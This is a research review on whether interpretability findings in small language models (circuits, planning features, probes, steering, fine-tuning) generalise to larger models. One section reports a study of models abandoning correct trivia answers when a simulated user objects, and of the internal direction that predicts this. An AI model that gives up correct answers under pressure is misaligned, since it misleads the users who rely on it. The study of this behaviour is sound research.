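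The models read four records from a world and predicted Y for several chosen values of X. Some records were observations, which are misleading here, and others were experiments in which X had been set directly. Xun counted a world as correct if the model's predictions clearly rose with X, reversed if they clearly fell, and flat if they hardly changed.

A model with 25.7 million parameters, trained and tested on experiments alone, got 41 of the 50 worlds right and reversed four. Another, trained and tested on a mixture of experiments and observations, got 18 right and reversed 19. When Xun deleted the observations from the second model's prompt, it got seven of nine gradable worlds right, so it could already use experiments, but the observations had been overriding that ability.

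The effect reappeared in models with 0.93 billion parameters. With mixed records, 31.8% of worlds came out reversed, compared with 6% with experiments alone. Chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference that large. (No whole number of worlds out of 50 gives 31.8%, so some responses were probably ungradable. Fourteen out of 44 would fit.)

When the small model was retrained, mostly the same worlds came out reversed. The second training run reversed 18 worlds, and 14 of them were among the 19 that the first run had reversed, compared with about seven expected by chance. Across worlds, the slopes of the predictions correlated at 0.83 between these two runs and at 0.87 between another pair.

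For the larger model, Xun claims only that the effect persists as a rate. Two models with similar rates can still reverse very different sets of worlds. If one reverses 19 of 50 worlds and the other reverses 16, they could have all 16 in common or none. A researcher who wanted to use the small model to predict which questions would mislead the larger one would need to compare the two models case by case, as Xun did with the training runs.

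The larger model was also worse at the task, despite having 36 times as many parameters. With experiments alone, it got 14 worlds right and gave flat predictions in 33, while the small model got 41 right. The larger model's low reversal rate of 6% is partly a floor effect, because a model that barely responds to X can't reverse X's effect. Among the worlds where predictions clearly rose or fell, it reversed three of 17 (18%), compared with four of 45 (9%) for the small model.

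### How large the size gaps are

| Study | Models compared | Largest size ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Trott | Pythia, 14M to 410M | 29 |
| Tigges and colleagues, circuits | Pythia, 70M to 2.8B | 40 |
| Tigges and colleagues, names algorithm | Pythia, 160M to 2.8B | 18 |
| Merullo and colleagues, full circuit | GPT-2 small to medium | 3 |
| Shao and colleagues | Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 8 |
| Shao and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 6 |
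| Venkatesh | Pythia, 160M to 6.9B | 43 |
| Venkatesh | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 7B | 14 |
| Xun | Custom models, 25.7M to 0.93B | 36 |

Some of these size ratios are large, but they come from the small end of the range of model sizes. The largest model in any of these comparisons has 8 billion parameters, while a model 40 times the size of a 4-billion-parameter one would have 160 billion. Nearly all the comparisons are also between models in the same family, which share a basic design and most of their training data. Moving from a small open model to a much larger one from another company changes size, design and training data at once.

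Shao and colleagues note that circuit searches in models much larger than 8 billion parameters are still rare. In one exception, a 2023 study, Tom Lieberum and colleagues examined how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions. According to Venkatesh, the standard techniques still worked at that size, but the researchers only partly understood what the components they found were doing.

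## Mechanisms that weaker models lack

Researchers have found circuits that recur across model sizes mostly on tasks that small models can already do. On harder tasks, they may look for a mechanism in a small model and find nothing. The mechanism may be absent, or present but not active enough to affect the answer. It may also be working normally while the test fails to detect it.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
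|---|---|
| Absent | Strengthening the likely components doesn't help, and the same test does find effects of the expected size where they exist |
| Present but unused | Strengthening particular components corrects wrong answers, and strengthening random ones doesn't |
| Undetected | A larger sample, a finer measure or another method finds an effect in the same model |

Absence is the hardest to establish, because the researcher first has to show that the mechanism isn't merely unused or undetected.

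### Planning one word ahead

A model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". To choose correctly, it must already represent the noun. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences like this. When the right word was "an", the 14-billion-parameter model chose it more than 80% of the time. The two smallest models always wrote "a", the more common word, and the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters fell in between.

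Hanna and Ameisen then studied the models with transcoders, which are extra networks that re-express a block's computation as a small set of interpretable features. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" became active before the article and raised the probability of "an". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had such features too, but far fewer were active when the models wrongly chose "a" than when they chose correctly. Multiplying the activations of these features by five made "an" much more likely on questions the models had failed, while doing the same to random features didn't help. Setting the features to zero on questions the models had answered correctly made "an" less likely.

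This is good evidence that the 4-billion-parameter model has the mechanism and underuses it. An ablation alone could only have damaged the few cases where the model already chose "an".

The smallest models are harder to judge. They seldom had any planning features active, which suggests that they lack the planning mechanism. But they never chose "an", so there were no correct answers to test by ablating features, and a transcoder can miss a feature that the model represents in an unusual way.

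*Selective Neuron Amplification in Transformer Language Models* (2026) claims more generally that some failures come from circuits that a model has but doesn't activate consistently. It also claims that a model's confidence before any intervention predicts whether amplifying those circuits will help. If that holds up elsewhere, researchers could use confidence to choose which wrong answers to try to repair.

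### Abandoning a correct answer

Aamir and Bin Adil tested whether a single direction in the residual stream makes a model give up a correct answer when a user objects. They fixed the test's rules in advance and tried to use it to show that this mechanism was absent.

They put 568 trivia questions to eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. After each answer, a simulated user objected in one of four ways: saying plainly that the answer seemed wrong, citing an expert, expressing distress, or appealing to what other people think. Each kind of objection had five wordings. A response counted as a reversal if the model had been right and then committed to a wrong answer. The models below 7 billion parameters had reversal rates of 17.9% to 44.2%, so a floor effect can't explain a null result here.

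For each question on which a model reversed under some objections and held firm under others, they took the difference between its average internal states in the two cases. Averaging these differences gave a candidate direction, which they tested on questions left out of the calculation. The direction passed if its AUROC was at least 0.70 and also beat a threshold from shuffled labels. (An AUROC of 0.5 is chance.)

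| Model | Questions with both outcomes | AUROC | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 17 | 0.678 | No |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61 | 0.632 | No |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66 | 0.617 | No |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75 | 0.778 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 61 | 0.720 | Yes |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 84 | 0.569 | No |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84 | 0.655 | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 | 0.710 | Yes |

No usable direction appeared in models with up to 3 billion parameters, and all three models with 7 billion or more passed. Aamir and Bin Adil tested no models between those sizes, so the results don't show whether a 4-billion-parameter model would pass.

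They argue that the models where the procedure failed really do lack the mechanism, because a positive control passed in every model. In the control, the same procedure looked for a direction that separates prompts with an objection from prompts without one, and it scored a perfect 1.000 all eight times. This rules out a broken procedure. But the two kinds of prompt contain different words, so the control was very easy, and a procedure that passes it could still miss a faint signal. A harder control would add an artificial signal of known strength to the internal states and measure how strong it must be for the procedure to find it.

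All of the small models except the 0.5-billion-parameter one beat their shuffled-label threshold, so their internal states carried some information about whether they were about to give in.

A rough calculation, assuming four responses per question, puts the standard error of each AUROC at about 0.03. The rise from 0.617 to 0.778 in Qwen is more than three times the standard error of the difference, but the rise from 0.655 to 0.710 in Llama could easily be noise. The two smaller Llama models also aren't independent evidence, since Meta made them by cutting down the 8-billion-parameter model and retraining what was left.

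Some of the Qwen step could come from the wording of the objections. Each model received each kind of objection only once per question, so a reversal and a non-reversal on the same question always followed different kinds. A direction that only detects plain objections would therefore predict reversals in any model that reverses more often after them. Qwen 7B reversed after the plain objection but not the distressed one on 49 questions, and did the opposite on 15. For Qwen 3B, the counts were 35 and 28. Aamir and Bin Adil checked this by computing a separate direction for each kind of objection. These directions all pointed partly the same way, so the main direction doesn't only detect wording, but wording may still have raised its score.

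### What the three ablations can rule out

Aamir and Bin Adil ablated the direction at every layer in three of the models, using held-out questions that the model answered correctly both with and without the ablation.

| Model | Reversals before ablation | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B (failed) | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (passed) | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
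| Llama 3.1 8B (passed) | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |

The ablation had a clear effect only in Qwen 7B. Llama's interval excludes a fall of 4.8 points, so an effect as large as Qwen 7B's is unlikely there. Qwen 1.5B's interval includes a fall of that size, so its null result is weaker evidence against such an effect. The estimates for the two Qwen models differ by 2.7 points, with a 95% interval from about −2.7 to +8.1. The data therefore don't show that the ablation had a larger effect in Qwen 7B than in Qwen 1.5B.

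Qwen 7B lost 27% of its reversals. The same proportional loss from the smaller model's 24.0% reversal rate would be 6.5 points, just outside that model's interval. The null result is therefore somewhat stronger if effects are proportional to the reversal rate.

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the margin by which a direction passes predicts whether removing it will change behaviour. Three ablations are weak evidence for this, and contrary to the prediction, the direction that failed had a larger estimated effect than the one that barely passed. Qwen 14B passed and would have been a useful fourth case, but they postponed its ablation because of a spending limit. Their negative control was the ablation in a different model, Qwen 1.5B. Removing an unrelated direction from Qwen 7B would better test whether the 4.8-point fall came from general disruption.

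Withdrawn answers can't explain the fall. If the ablation had made Qwen 7B withdraw its answers instead of switching to wrong ones, reversals would have dropped without the model becoming any firmer. But withdrawals also fell slightly, from 2.0% to 1.5%. For Llama, Aamir and Bin Adil got the +1.4 in the table by counting withdrawn answers as non-reversals, and +0.4, with an interval from −3.8 to +4.7, by excluding them. They also found that at least half of the apparent withdrawals in each model were other kinds of reply, such as when a model was told that its friends disagreed and might answer that it had no friends.

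The small models often give in, so they must have some mechanism for it. They may do it through several directions, through different directions on different questions, or in a way that no single direction captures. The study can show at most that they lack one particular kind of mechanism.

### Readable before causal

A probe may read a quantity from a weak model's internal states even though ablating or steering along the same direction changes nothing. One interpretation is that the information is present but unused. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) argues that this is a normal stage of training, in which representations become readable before they affect the output.

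Xun trained probes on six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. The probes were almost perfect (AUROC of at least 0.990) by step 1,000 of 143,000. The models' own answers improved much later. In the largest model, the score it gave the right answer barely separated the cases at first (AUROC of 0.524) and reached 0.909 only at the last checkpoint. Xun then steered each model along the probe's direction. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect was indistinguishable from that of steering along random directions.

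The first half of this is convincing, although the probes may have been detecting the wording of the prompts. A model at step 1,000 can barely do the tasks, so it probably has not computed the answers that the probes appear to detect.

The causal claim is weaker because steering still had no clear effect at the end of training, so Xun never observed a representation becoming causal. The test may also have been too insensitive. The largest effect anywhere was 0.016 logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities). A random direction typically had an effect of 0.029 logits in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and 0.033 in the 12-billion-parameter one, so an effect of 0.016 would have been indistinguishable from noise. The standard push was also small, with a length of 1, compared with a typical component of 2.16 along the probe's direction in the fully trained 12-billion-parameter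 model. Xun also reports flat results at the other strengths tried. A repetition on OLMo-2, another open family, gave similar results but covered only two sizes, and Xun rates it as weak.

Stronger pushes do work in other models. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) scaled the push to the length of the residual stream, mostly using between a quarter and four times that length. They steered all 17 models they tested, the smallest of which had 0.6 billion parameters. They also built their directions from average differences instead of probe weights, so push size may not be the only reason their result differs from Xun's.

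*Where's the Plan?* (2026) provides evidence that doesn't depend on timing that a model can contain readable information without using it. In three model families, information about a planned word became easier to read as models grew. Activation patching found places where that information controlled the output, but only in models of particular sizes and designs. A good probe result in a 4-billion-parameter model is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the information the probe reads.

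### Choosing a letter in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) had to study the largest Chinchilla model because the smaller ones couldn't pick the letter of the right option in a multiple-choice question. They scored three sizes on MMLU, first by which letter the model ranked highest and then by which option text it ranked highest.

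| Chinchilla model | Scored by letter | Scored by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 27% |
| 7B | 26% | 32% |
| 70B | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored only 1 point above the 25% guess rate when graded by letter, but 7 points above it when graded by text. This suggests that the model could identify some of the right answers but couldn't turn them into letters. Lieberum and colleagues checked this with questions that needed no knowledge, where the model only had to give the letter next to a specified word. Again, only the largest model beat chance.

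In the 70-billion-parameter model, 45 components accounted for 80% of the direct push towards the right letter. Some were attention heads that attend to the correct option's letter and copy it to the output. The researchers did not search the 7-billion-parameter model for such heads, so it may have failed because it lacked them or because they were too weak to matter.

The model size at which this ability appears is not fixed. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that the ability appeared late because multiple-choice questions were rare in the training data, and later models support this. Qwen-2.5 0.5B has a fourteenth of the parameters of the Chinchilla model that failed, yet it does well on easy four-option science questions that it answers with a letter. A mechanism that was missing from a 7-billion-parameter model in 2023 may be present in a far smaller one now, so a null result in an old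 model is weak evidence about a new model of the same size.

### Fine-tuning a weak model until it can do the task

Researchers can also raise a low baseline by training the model. *TinySQL* (Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues, 2025) trained three models with 33 million to 1 billion parameters to turn English requests into SQL, a language for querying databases. On the simplest set of requests, accuracy rose from 2–24% to 90–93%, while scores on general tasks fell by only 3 to 5 points. The researchers then looked for circuits in the trained models. Training solves the problem of low accuracy, but training on 76,500 examples may also have created the circuits they found.

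The best evidence that fine-tuning reveals an existing mechanism comes from a task about boxes. The prompt says what each of seven boxes contains and then asks about one of them. Llama-7B got 66% right, where chance is 14%, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic got 82%. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) mean-ablated all but 72 of the original model's attention heads, and it still got 66%. The same heads scored 72% and 73% in the fine-tuned versions. Copying these heads' activations from a fine-tuned version into the original model also improved the original.

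Prakash and colleagues report that the original model's circuit recovers 88% or 89% of the fine-tuned models' performance. The original model already had most of that performance. Of the 16 points gained, the original heads supply 6 or 7 on their own, and the rest requires other components. When they searched the fine-tuned models directly, they found circuits with 175 heads that included nearly all of the original ones. So fine-tuning improved the old mechanism and added to it. Unlike a weak model, Llama-7B was also well above chance before fine-tuning.

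In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to earlier work and chose arithmetic tasks on which their models began with low accuracy. They described each circuit as nodes (components) and edges (connections between them). When they fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B, edges changed two to three times as fast as nodes. They interpret this as fine-tuning rewiring existing components into a new circuit.

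Part of that ratio may come from the counting method. A component stays in the circuit as long as any one of its connections does, so connections can be added or removed while the list of components hardly changes. The circuits from before fine-tuning are also hard to interpret. They reproduced at least 77% of the model's behaviour, but the model was mostly wrong, so they are largely circuits for producing wrong answers.

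*Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) goes further and describes the mechanisms that appear in a fine-tuned Mistral-7B as "fundamentally absent" from the original. The task was the one about Mary and John, which GPT-2 Small can do with under a fiftieth of the parameters, so it would be surprising if the original Mistral had no similar mechanisms. It may instead struggle with the format, as Llama-3.1 8B did on the same task. Training for reasoning may change more. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) compares models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters before and after such training, and concludes that the training reorganises how their internal states develop over a chain of written reasoning.

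Fine-tuning seems to strengthen existing mechanisms when a model is already competent, but the evidence is too weak to show whether this also holds for models that can barely do the task at first. A researcher could test a particular model by also training it on a second task, with the same number of examples, based on an invented rule that it can't have met before. If it learned the real task much faster, it probably had some of the mechanism already. The researcher could then copy activations from the model fine-tuned on the real task into the original, as Prakash and colleagues did, and see whether the original's later layers can use them.

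### From 4 billion parameters to the strongest systems

A 72-billion-parameter model is 18 times the size of a 4-billion-parameter one. Developers generally don't release parameter counts for the strongest current systems, so the public doesn't know how much larger those are. A parameter ratio wouldn't capture the whole gap, because those systems have also had far more training to reason in writing and use tools.

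The gap is visible on two-hop questions that a model must answer without writing out its steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, correctly answered nearly all the questions in one set. The best model in the July forum study, with 1.7 billion parameters, correctly answered fewer than half the questions in a different set.

Wu and colleagues cover the middle of the range better than anyone else in this literature. Their 17 models include Qwen3-4B and five models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They added the direction for a concept, such as "Paris", and measured how much this raised the log-probability of words related to it compared with words related to a rival concept, such as "Tokyo". The effect was +6.9 in Qwen3-4B.

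| Larger model | Steering effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | +5.5 | +4.5 to +6.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B | +22.9 | +18.5 to +27.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.9 | +2.7 to +7.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +4.5 | +3.0 to +6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +7.1 | +6.0 to +8.3 |

Steering clearly works at these sizes, but it is unclear whether it gets stronger or weaker with size. With a fixed raw push, it had seemed to grow steadily across the Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but the same push was a different fraction of the residual stream in each model. After Wu and colleagues corrected for this and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts, the slope was +0.31 per doubling of size, with an interval from −0.11 to +0.73. That interval accounts only for the choice of concepts. A regression on the five models' averages, which also accounts for irregular differences between models, gives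 an interval of roughly −3.7 to +4.3, so the data are compatible with a substantial trend in either direction.

They also disabled the neurons most important for Chinese or for English in all 17 models. Disabling the Chinese neurons harmed predictions of Chinese text more than English text in every model. Disabling the English neurons harmed English more than Chinese in only five, including Qwen3-32B but not Qwen3-4B. A researcher who tested only Qwen3-4B and assumed that Qwen3-32B worked the same way would have been right about Chinese but wrong about English. The English results also changed when Wu and colleagues ranked the neurons by a different method, so part of the difference between models may come from the measurement.

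None of this evidence concerns multi-step reasoning, where a 4-billion-parameter model's baseline performance is likely to be too low. The table shows how far researchers have tested the main findings. A dash means that none of these studies ran the test.

| Finding | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm for completing names | Similar from 160M to 2.8B | – |
| Direction for abandoning right answers | Passed at 7B, 8B and 14B; ablation worked only at 7B | – |
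| Components for answering or declining | Found from 3B to 14B | – |
| Planning "a" or "an" | Weak at 4B and 8B, reliable at 14B | – |
| Planning a whole line towards its rhyme | Little sign up to 14B; replication failed at 27B | Found in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Steering towards a concept | Works from 0.6B to 72B | – |
| Heads that choose an option's letter | – | Found in Chinchilla 70B |
| Swapping the bridge in a two-hop question | Works in some models from 0.6B to 27B | Works in Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
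| Ablating the J-space across 14 tasks | – | Selective in Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The rhyme result shows most clearly why a null result in weaker models shouldn't be generalised to stronger ones. Hanna and Ameisen recount that researchers at Anthropic found Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a rhyming word such as "rabbit" in advance and builds a line that leads up to it. The larger models in the Qwen-3 family rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme early, but seldom shaped the rest of the line to fit. A researcher with only those models could have concluded that language models don't plan this way.

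People working at the company that owned the model ran all the closed-model tests. Outside researchers can't repeat them, but they can run the same ablations on open models of 27 to 72 billion parameters if they have the hardware. That would show whether a null result at 4 billion parameters persists once the baseline is high enough for an ablation to lower it.
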